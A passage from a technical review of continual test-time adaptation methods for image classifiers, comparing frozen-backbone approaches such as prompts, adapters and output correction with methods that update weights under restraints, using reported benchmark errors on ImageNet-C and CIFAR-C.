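2. Blend the stored prompts, giving most weight to those with the closest statistics.
3. Run the batch with the blended prompt. If this removes at least 20% of the distance from the source statistics, refine the blend with one training step and update the stored prompts.
4. Otherwise, train a new prompt for 50 steps and add it to the set.

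On ImageNet-C, DPCore finished with 14 stored prompts and 39.9% error, compared with 55.8% for the unadapted ViT-Base. On an irregular stream, it stored 25 prompts and its error rose only to 42.1%. ViDA's error rose from 43.4% to 52.1%, and Tent's rose from 51.0% to 57.1%, which is worse than no adaptation. Part of DPCore's lead may come from fitting the prompt to each batch before predicting on that batch, which it appears to do, unlike methods that follow the standard protocol.

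### How stored prompts can drift

DPCore carries forward its prompts and their statistics, and both can change. If w_j is the weight of stored prompt p_j in the blend and p_t is the refined blend, the update is

p_j ← p_j + 0.999 w_j (p_t − p_j)

A prompt with a weight of 0.9 moves 90% of the way to the refined blend in one batch. Small weights matter too, because their effect accumulates over batches. Zhang and colleagues count 782 batches per corruption on ImageNet-C. Over that many batches, a constant weight of 0.01 would almost entirely replace a stored prompt, while a weight of 0.0001 would move it about 8% of the way. A prompt for fog is therefore preserved through a long run of night images only if its weight on those images is very close to zero.

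DPCore lets its stored standard deviations rise but never fall, which Zhang and colleagues say stops them from becoming negative. The rule is unnecessary, because each update moves a stored value only part of the way towards another positive number, which can't make it negative. On a long stream, the rule could also let a few unusual batches inflate the stored values permanently, making DPCore worse at recognising conditions.

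Zhang and colleagues prove that a simplified version assigns every batch to the right group, whatever order the batches arrive in. The proof assumes that batches from the same group are always closer to each other than to batches from any other group. The simplified version also updates only the nearest prompt, which rules out the gradual overwriting described above. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned prompts don't depend on the order either, but this doesn't follow, because training on the same batches in a different order usually produces a different prompt.

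In the driving test, DPCore's score rose from 62.1% to 62.8% mIoU over three regular rounds. Over three irregular rounds it fell from 61.4% to 60.7%, still well above the source model's score. The method assumes that each batch comes from a single condition and sets no limit on the number of stored prompts.

### FOA searches without gradients

FOA (forward-optimisation adaptation), which Niu and colleagues introduced in 2024, also adds trainable tokens to a transformer's input. It chooses their values by trial and error, using a search method called covariance matrix adaptation:

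1. Keep a normal distribution over possible prompts.
2. Draw several candidates from it, and run the batch through the frozen network once with each.
3. Score each candidate by the entropy of its predictions and by how far its feature statistics are from the source statistics.
4. Shift the distribution towards the best candidates, and continue from there on the next batch.

FOA avoids the memory that backpropagation needs, so Maharana and colleagues recommend it for small devices. However, every candidate requires another pass through the network.

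FOA carries forward the mean and covariance of its search distribution. These can drift even though FOA computes no gradients, because a prompt that makes the model give the same confident answer to every input still minimizes entropy. The source statistics help guard against this, since such a prompt would probably also make the features look unlike source features. The search distribution could also narrow during a long run of foggy images and then take time to widen again when the input changes to night scenes.

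### TDA stores confident examples

TDA (training-free dynamic adapter), introduced by Karmanov and colleagues in 2024, works with vision-language models such as CLIP. CLIP turns an image and a written description of each class into vectors, and chooses the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's. TDA updates no parameters and instead keeps two small stores of image features from the stream.

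The positive store holds the most confident examples of each predicted class. A new image with feature vector f gets a bonus for class c of

a Σ_i exp(−b(1 − f·f_i))

where the sum covers the stored images labelled c. All the vectors have length 1, so f·f_i is 1 when two images have the same features. The constants a and b set the size of the bonus and how quickly it shrinks as images become less alike. The negative store uses less certain examples to lower the scores of classes they probably don't belong to.

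Errors can still persist. Suppose CLIP confidently labels a foggy truck "car", and TDA stores the image under that label. With b = 5, another foggy truck whose similarity to the stored image is 0.9 gets a bonus of 0.61a towards "car", while a clear truck with a similarity of 0.5 gets 0.08a. The mistake mainly affects images similar to the stored one, whereas a change to a shared bias would affect every image.

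Each stored image adds at most *a*, and TDA stores only a few images per class, so their total effect is bounded, unlike the effect of parameter drift in Tent. But TDA replaces a stored example only with a more confident one, so a very confident mistake may stay for the rest of the stream. Freezing the encoder helps by keeping old features comparable with new ones.

### LAME corrects one batch at a time

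LAME (Laplacian adjusted maximum-likelihood estimation), which Boudiaf and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes only the output probabilities. Gan and colleagues cite it as a way to adapt without the risk of damaging the network. LAME assumes that images with similar features usually belong to the same class. It starts with the network's probabilities p and repeatedly computes corrected ones, z, until they settle:

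z_ik ∝ p_ik exp(Σ_j w_ij z_jk)

Here i and j are images in the same batch, k is a class, and w_ij is large when the two images have similar features.

In the earlier example, the foggy truck had probabilities of 0.6 for car, 0.3 for truck and 0.1 for bus. Suppose the batch also contains two similar images, each with a weight of 1 and probabilities of 0.05 for car, 0.9 for truck and 0.05 for bus. One step raises the foggy image's truck probability from 0.3 to 0.70, which corrects the prediction.

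The same calculation can make a correct prediction wrong. If an image of a truck starts with a probability of 0.6 for truck and 0.3 for car, and its batch contains two similar-looking cars, one step raises the probability for car to 0.7. LAME is therefore best suited to video, where neighbouring frames often show the same object, and is riskier when similar-looking images come from different classes.

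LAME keeps nothing from one batch to the next. It produces the same output for a given batch regardless of what it processed earlier, so it cannot forget or accumulate errors. It can still be less accurate than the source model on every batch.

### What carrying nothing forward costs

All these methods fit one description. Let s_t be everything that a system carries into batch t, including prompts, stored examples, running statistics and any trained weights. The system makes predictions F(x_t, s_t) and then updates what it carries:

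s_{t+1} = U(s_t, x_t)

If s never changes, earlier batches cannot affect later predictions. The system therefore cannot forget, but it also cannot do better the tenth time it encounters fog than the first. It can learn from experience only if its predictions depend on s, and then a bad update to s can make them worse. Regular resets, as in RDumb, are a compromise that limits how long any batch can influence later predictions.

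Zhang and colleagues' tests of DPCore's parts on ImageNet-C show how much carrying information forward can help. The last column gives computing time relative to Tent.

| What the system carries forward | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, updated throughout | 50.8% | 1.0 |
| No useful prompt; it trains a new one for each batch | 48.3% | 11.4 |
| A set of prompts for different conditions | 39.9% | 1.8 |

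Starting with a new prompt for each batch was slightly better than using one prompt for everything, but much worse than keeping several. It was also slow, since the system had to relearn the same correction hundreds of times. When Zhang and colleagues stored sets of normalisation parameters instead of prompts, the error was 45.1%, compared with 51.0% for Tent. Keeping separate parameters for different conditions therefore seems to help even when those parameters belong to the backbone.

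Adaptation can also help a model in conditions it was not adapted to. Liu and colleagues adapted ViT-Base to ten ImageNet-C corruptions, stopped all updates and tested it on the other five. The unadapted model had 49.9% error on these five, CoTTA 48.0% and ViDA 42.3%. On low-contrast images, one of the five held-out corruptions, ViDA's adapters reduced the error from 91.4% to 68.2%.

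## How much adaptation a fixed backbone gives up

ViDA's adapters helped even on corruptions they had never trained on, so a fixed backbone can leave a lot of room to adapt. How much depends on what the added parts can do to the frozen network's features. Near the starting point φ₀, the system's output is roughly

f(x; θ₀, φ) ≈ f(x; θ₀, φ₀) + J(x)(φ − φ₀)

where J(x) holds the derivative of each output with respect to each trainable number. A system with few trainable numbers can change its predictions in only a few ways. This limits the damage from a bad update, since it can push only in those directions. It also limits adaptation capacity, the range of shifts the system can correct: if a correction lies outside those directions, no learning rate or loss will reach it.

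### A shift that scaling cannot undo

Suppose a frozen classifier receives two channels. Channel 1 is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, and the classes are equally common. Channel 2 is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of the class. The classifier answers A whenever channel 1 is positive, so it is always right. If a shift then swaps the two channels, channel 1 contains only noise and the classifier's error rises to 50%.

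Training a scale and a shift for each channel cannot help. The classifier would read γx₁ + β, which still depends only on the noise, so the error stays at 50% for every γ and β. Refreshing the normalisation statistics does nothing either, because both channels have the same mean and variance as before. A 2×2 linear adapter can mix the channels:

x₁′ = w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂

x₂′ = w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂

With w₁₂ = w₂₁ = 1 and the other two weights at 0, the adapter swaps the channels back and the error returns to 0%. The adapter has four trainable parameters, the same number as two scales and two shifts, so parameter count is a poor guide to capacity. Maharana and colleagues describe this weakness in their survey, noting that normalisation layers rescale channels without using the correlations between them, and that adapting these layers assumes means and variances capture the distribution shift.

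The adapter can represent the correction, but the system has to find it without labels, and entropy minimisation would not do so. The adapter starts with w₁₁ = 1 and w₁₂ = 0. Channel 2 is now +1 and −1 equally often whatever the value of channel 1, so the updates to w₁₂ cancel on average. If an unbalanced batch moved w₁₂ anyway, positive and negative values of the same size would give the same entropy, even though, with w₁₁ at 0, a positive w₁₂ gets every answer right and a negative one gets every answer wrong.

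The correction also fails if the original conditions return while the adapter is still swapping channels, because the classifier then receives noise again and clean error is 50%. Adding the two channels together gives about 16% error in both conditions, and no fixed weighting has a lower average. To reach 0% in both, the system has to identify the current condition and keep a separate adapter for each one.

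Restricting the system to scales and shifts would not have made it safe, either. A negative γ reverses every prediction on source images.

### Mixing channels in a real network

Song and colleagues tested the parts of EcoTTA's modules separately on CIFAR-100-C, using the robust WideResNet-40. Error was 41.1% with refreshed statistics alone and 36.3% with the full modules. It was 40.1% with only the extra normalisation layer, which rescales each channel separately, and 38.2% with only the convolution block, which mixes channels. Most of the gain therefore required the convolution block's ability to combine features, as in the swap example.

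Song and colleagues also tried two standard attention modules. The one that rescales whole channels gave 40.5% error, and the one that rescales both channels and image regions gave 40.9%. They suspect that attention is hard to train without labels, which would explain these results equally well.

Tent trains only scales and shifts, but it reached 38.3% on the same network, better than EcoTTA's normalisation layers alone. It trains them throughout the network, and the fixed convolutions in between mix the rescaled channels, so many small per-channel changes can combine into a correction that none could make alone.

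The number of attachment points matters for a similar reason. With modules at only one or two points, EcoTTA barely changed the intermediate features and adapted poorly. Four or five points worked best, and increasing the number to eight used more memory without lowering the error. AuxAdapt, which corrects only the output, did barely better than refreshed statistics when it was reset at each new corruption, and slightly worse when it wasn't.

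### Fixed and moving backbones on ImageNet-C

Song and colleagues also compared EcoTTA with methods that change the pretrained weights, using two versions of ResNet-50. The more robust version had been trained on heavily altered images. They averaged the errors over ten orderings of the 15 corruptions.

| Method | Pretrained weights it changes | Standard ResNet-50 error | Robust ResNet-50 error | Memory |
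|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | None | 82.4% | 74.4% | 91 MB |
| Refreshed statistics only | None | 72.2% | 57.9% | 91 MB |
| Tent | γ and β | 66.2% | 56.1% | 1,486 MB |
| EATA | γ and β | 63.8% | 54.9% | 1,486 MB |
| CoTTA | All | 62.6% | 54.6% | 3,132 MB |
| EcoTTA, four modules | None | 64.6% | 55.2% | 438 MB |
| EcoTTA, five modules | None | 63.4% | 54.4% | 747 MB |

On the standard network, CoTTA beat EcoTTA by 0.8 to 2.0 points. With four modules, EcoTTA kept 79% of CoTTA's gain over refreshed statistics and used 14% of the memory. With five, it kept 92% of the gain and used 24% of the memory. On the robust network, EcoTTA with five modules beat CoTTA by 0.2 points.

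These gaps are small. The standard deviation across corruption orders was about three points for both methods, and without the results for each order, we cannot tell how consistent the lead was. The survey by Maharana and colleagues lists much lower errors for both methods on the standard network (56.2% for CoTTA and 57.5% for EcoTTA) without explaining the difference, but it also ranks CoTTA ahead.

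The comparison also changes several things at once. EcoTTA trained its modules on labelled source images before deployment, while CoTTA had no such step, and the two methods use different losses. When Song and colleagues gave EcoTTA a consistency loss like CoTTA's in the driving test, the two methods scored the same in the first round. On this evidence, a fixed backbone loses a point or two at most, provided that the modules can mix features and sit at several depths.

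Freezing most of a network can even improve adaptation. Maharana, Zhang and Guo (2024), in *PALM*, describe earlier work on surgical fine-tuning, in which researchers used correct labels to adapt networks to corrupted images. Training only the first convolutional block worked better than training the whole network, because corruptions mostly change simple visual features, which the early layers process.

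Nguyen, Qiao and Peng (2024) argue in *Adaptive Cascading Network for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* that partial freezing puts the features and classifier out of alignment if the features change and the classifier doesn't, so they update both together. They report about 9 points higher accuracy than CoTTA with batches of 16. They also gave their network special training to prepare it for adaptation, so the gain may not come from the alignment. Adapters carry the same risk because they pass altered features to a frozen classifier, though EcoTTA's penalty on feature changes should reduce it.

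### EATA restrains weights by importance

A less drastic option is to let the pretrained weights move and restrain them. EATA trains γ and β, as Tent does, with a filter on the images and a penalty on the weights:

L = Σ_i s_i H(p_i) + λ Σ_j F_j (θ_j − θ₀,j)²

The filter sets s_i to zero for images with high-entropy predictions. It also skips images whose predictions closely resemble the recent average, so a long run of similar frames does not dominate the updates.

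F_j is the Fisher information of weight j, the average squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to that weight. Before deployment, EATA estimates it from images like the source data. The Fisher penalty constrains each weight according to how much the source predictions depend on it, while freezing part of a network selects weights by their location.

This does not limit adaptation when a shift can be corrected through weights the source model hardly uses. Suppose a third channel stays at zero on clear images and responds only in fog. Its weight in the classifier has zero Fisher information, so EATA can change it freely without affecting clean accuracy. In the swap example, however, w₁₁ and w₁₂ have the same Fisher information, because giving weight to a noisy channel also disturbs the source predictions. The penalty then restricts the change that the new condition requires.

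The estimate of F describes the network at θ₀ and treats each weight separately, so it becomes less reliable as the weights move further from θ₀ or change together.

### ROID averages with the source model

ROID, the method of Marsden and colleagues, needs only the source weights, not the source-like images that EATA requires. It trains the scales and shifts of whatever normalisation layers the network has, so storing their original values takes little memory. After each gradient step, it mixes the result with the source model:

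θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

The researchers reason that the source weights generalise well and the adapted weights fit current conditions better. Averaging two networks usually works if one was adapted from the other and their weights are still close. When the researchers added this averaging to Tent and adapted the model to one corruption, it still improved on that corruption and avoided most of the damage on other corruptions and clean images.

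ROID also changes the loss. It gives more weight to images whose predictions are confident and differ from the recent average, and it stops pushing probabilities up once they exceed 0.99. Tent, by contrast, can keep lowering entropy by enlarging its scores.

The averaging step pulls each weight back toward its source value. Suppose each gradient step covers 1% of the remaining distance to the weight's best value. With α = 0.99, each averaging step moves the weight 1% of the way back to its source value, so the weight settles about halfway between the two. With α = 0.999, it settles about 91% of the way to its best value. Averaging limits harmful updates in the same way, so a value of α that halves the damage from bad pseudo-labels also halves the benefit from good ones.

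### PALM chooses which layers to train

PALM uses the incoming images to choose which layers to train. It softens the model's predictions, measures their distance from a uniform distribution over the classes, and computes the gradient of that distance for every layer. (The paper defines the distance as KL(p‖u), where u is the uniform distribution, but its gradient formula is for the reverse, KL(u‖p).) PALM trains the layers where this gradient is small and freezes the rest. The rationale is that uncertain predictions produce small gradients, so layers with small gradients need more adaptation. A gradient can also be small because a layer has little influence on the output, in which case training that layer would achieve little.

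Within the chosen layers, each weight gets its own step size. PALM estimates the weight's sensitivity as S = |θ · ∂L/∂θ|, where L is now the distance from uniform predictions, and updates a running average:

Ŝ ← aS + (1 − a)Ŝ

step size = base rate × |S − Ŝ| / Ŝ

If the running average was 0.04, the new sensitivity is 0.10 and a is 0.5, the average becomes 0.07 and the step size is 43% of the base rate. If the sensitivity had stayed at 0.04, the step size would be almost zero. PALM therefore adapts faster when conditions change than when they are steady. When a is at least 0.5, as its designers recommend, the step size never exceeds the base rate, so some of PALM's stability may simply come from smaller steps.

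PALM freezes some layers, but it does not keep the backbone fixed. It chooses which layers to update based on the current weights and images, so a layer that it freezes now may already have drifted and may change again later. Only a layer that PALM never selects is sure to keep its source weights. According to the survey by Maharana and colleagues, about 63% of the parameters PALM selects are batch-normalisation scales and shifts.

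On CIFAR-10-C, the survey reports average errors of 15.5% for PALM, 16.2% for CoTTA and 16.8% for EcoTTA. PALM was the worst of the three on the first corruption (25.8%, against 24.3% and 23.8%) and the best on the last (15.4%, against 17.3% and 20.5%). This is consistent with PALM carrying useful learning from one corruption to the next, though one pass through 15 corruptions cannot show whether that learning lasts.

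### The objection to a constant tie

Lee and Chang (2024), in *Continual Momentum Filtering on Parameter Space for Online Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that methods such as ROID and EATA lose flexibility by constantly tying the model to a frozen source. The spring calculation supports this, because a weight that has to move far stops short for as long as the tie lasts, even after thousands of correct updates.

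Their method, CMF, ties the adapting model to a reference model that can itself move. The reference μ starts at θ₀, and three averages follow each gradient step:

1. Pull the reference back towards the source: μ ← αμ + (1 − α)θ₀.
2. Move it towards the adapted weights: μ ← βμ + (1 − β)θ.
3. Pull the adapted weights towards the reference: θ ← αθ + (1 − α)μ.

A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, sets β. If β and α are both 0.99 in the spring example, the weight settles two thirds of the way to its best value instead of halfway.

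Lee and Chang compared the methods on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-D109, the set of images in different styles.

| Error (%) | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C, ViT | ImageNet-D109, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-D109, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 82.0 | 60.2 | 58.8 | 53.6 |
| Tent | 85.7 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 76.8 |
| CoTTA | 82.0 | 59.6 | 55.3 | 53.3 |
| EATA | 72.5 | 51.8 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| ROID | 69.5 | 50.7 | 50.9 | 46.9 |
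| CMF | 67.6 | 49.0 | 49.4 | 44.5 |

CMF beat ROID by 1.5 to 2.9 points in all four columns and in the four others that Lee and Chang report, so ROID's fixed tie seems to hurt performance. But CMF loosens the tie without removing it. Step 1 keeps pulling the reference back to θ₀, and if the filter models the reference as never moving by itself, CMF reduces to ROID's averaging. Tent, which has no tie, was worse than the source model in two of the four columns.

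A reference that can move can also drift with the model as the model gets worse. CMF, whose constraint is looser, did better than ROID in Lee and Chang's tests, but its error was almost twice ROID's when Kim and colleagues trained γ and β on CIFAR-100-C, apparently with very small batches.

EATA was unstable on another transformer that Lee and Chang tested on ImageNet-C. Its error averaged 76.2% over four runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 51.8% for the source model. CoTTA barely differed from the source model in three of the columns above, although Song and colleagues measured a 20-point improvement on ImageNet-C. A very low learning rate could explain CoTTA's small effect in the table, which probably understates what the method can do.

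### Forecasting models with a trainable correction

Two studies from 2026 test frozen backbones outside image recognition. The models in both learn from correct answers, so neither study involves the feedback from wrong pseudo-labels that drives collapse in continual test-time adaptation.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the ranked-entropy group) tests three large forecasting models on five series each, such as electricity use or traffic, which gives 15 combinations. Each model predicts the next 96 values of a series. The researchers froze the models and trained a scale and a shift for each of the 96 steps, updating them as the true values arrived.

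In 12 of the 15 cases, the adapter reduced the frozen model's error by 15% to 83%. On the weather series, it multiplied the error by 2.9 to 22, depending on the model. Freezing the weights could not prevent this, because the adapter is applied to the output and nothing limits how far it can move a forecast.

The gains depended on giving the adapter all 96 future values immediately after each forecast, information no deployed system could have. When true values arrived only as they would in deployment, under two different schedules, the adapter did worse than the frozen model in 29 of 30 tests.

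Giving the adapter more capacity would not have been enough. Han and colleagues fitted richer corrections offline, using the forecast errors that would have been known at the time, but these removed at most 23% of the error. Slower adaptation did help. When full feedback was delayed by 96 steps, the adapter's error was typically 60% higher than the frozen model's, and averaging over roughly the last 1,000 updates reduced that gap to 5%.

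They also tried blending the frozen and adapted forecasts, weighting each by its past errors. With delayed feedback, the blend's error was typically within 0.3% of the frozen model's and at worst 17.7% above it. This fallback takes little extra compute with a frozen backbone, but setting the weights requires true values, which an image classifier does not get after deployment.

### Text models trained on one task after another

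Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained the language model BERT on four labelled tasks in turn: textual entailment, paraphrase, grammatical acceptability and sentiment. One version updated every weight. Another used LoRA, which freezes the backbone and adds low-rank matrices much like ViDA's. A third updated the weights under a Fisher penalty of the kind EATA uses.

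Forgetting here is the average drop in accuracy on the first three tasks between the end of training on each and the end of the sequence. The last column adds that loss back to the final accuracy to give the average accuracy on the four tasks, each measured just after the model learned it.

| Method | Forgetting (points) | Final accuracy | Implied accuracy just after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 19.9 | 64.5% | 79.4% |
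| Fisher penalty | 15.5 | 67.0% | 78.6% |
| Frozen backbone with LoRA | 0.6 | 59.5% | 60.0% |

LoRA almost eliminated forgetting but still finished with the lowest accuracy, because it had learned much less to begin with. Always giving the more common answer scores about 60% on the standard validation sets for these tasks, so LoRA may have had very little to forget. A low forgetting score is therefore no evidence of successful adaptation. LoRA's low accuracy does not show that a frozen backbone lacks the capacity for these tasks, because all the methods used the same small learning rate and LoRA usually needs a larger one. The Fisher-penalty runs used different random seeds from the other two, so small differences between the rows mean little.

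Pandey also froze varying shares of the network. Forgetting was about the same with 86.5% or 93% of the parameters frozen as with none frozen, and it dropped sharply only above about 95%. That threshold does not hold for self-training, since Tent leaves more than 99% of the parameters fixed and can still cause forgetting.

### When to fix the weights and when to let them move

According to the survey by Maharana and colleagues, no theory yet relates the speed of adaptation, the speed of forgetting and the size of the shift. The choice of whether to freeze the backbone therefore rests on experiments, and four features of a deployment seem to matter most.

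How much adaptation a fixed backbone gives up depends partly on the severity and kind of shift. If the shift mainly changes the mean and spread of each channel, updating the normalization statistics or training scale and shift parameters may be enough. If it changes how features relate to each other, the trainable part has to mix features at more than one depth. Maharana and colleagues warn that prompts may lack the expressiveness for large shifts. A fixed backbone with well-placed trainable modules does not obviously have that problem, at least on corruptions as severe as ImageNet-C's. Severe shifts call for the most trainable capacity, but using it is also most dangerous then because the pseudo-labels are worse.

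The length of the stream also matters. CoTTA's lead over EcoTTA was measured on a stream with 5,000 images per corruption. On the much longer CCC streams, CoTTA did worse than the source model, so a small early advantage matters little there. EcoTTA's long-run stability depended on its penalty, so a long deployment needs some limit on drift whether or not the backbone is frozen.

The case for using a separate module or prompt for each condition is strongest when conditions recur. Separate modules avoid the compromise in the swap example, where one set of weights had to serve two incompatible conditions. A frozen backbone suits this arrangement because the features a stored module receives do not change while it is out of use. However, the system must be able to recognise returning conditions. If it cannot, a single set of weights tied to the source model, as in ROID, is probably safer than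 several modules applied to the wrong images.

Adaptation gains less when the source model is stronger. The best method beat refreshed statistics by 9.6 points on the standard ResNet-50 but by only 3.5 on the robust version, where the frozen backbone was no longer behind. When the gain is this small, a bad run loses more than the extra capacity is likely to add, which favours a frozen backbone or no adaptation at all.

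Network type is a weaker guide to choosing an adaptation method than it seems. The survey recommends adapters and prompts for transformers because batch-normalisation methods fail on networks that use layer normalisation. Refreshing batch statistics does fail on these networks, but training the layer-normalisation scales and shifts can work. ROID does this, and in Lee and Chang's tests it cut a vision transformer's error on ImageNet-C from 60.2% to 50.7%.

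A small labelled sample from the deployment would be more informative than any of these rules. With 400 labelled images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, which is small enough to detect a 20-point collapse but far too large to choose between CoTTA and EcoTTA.
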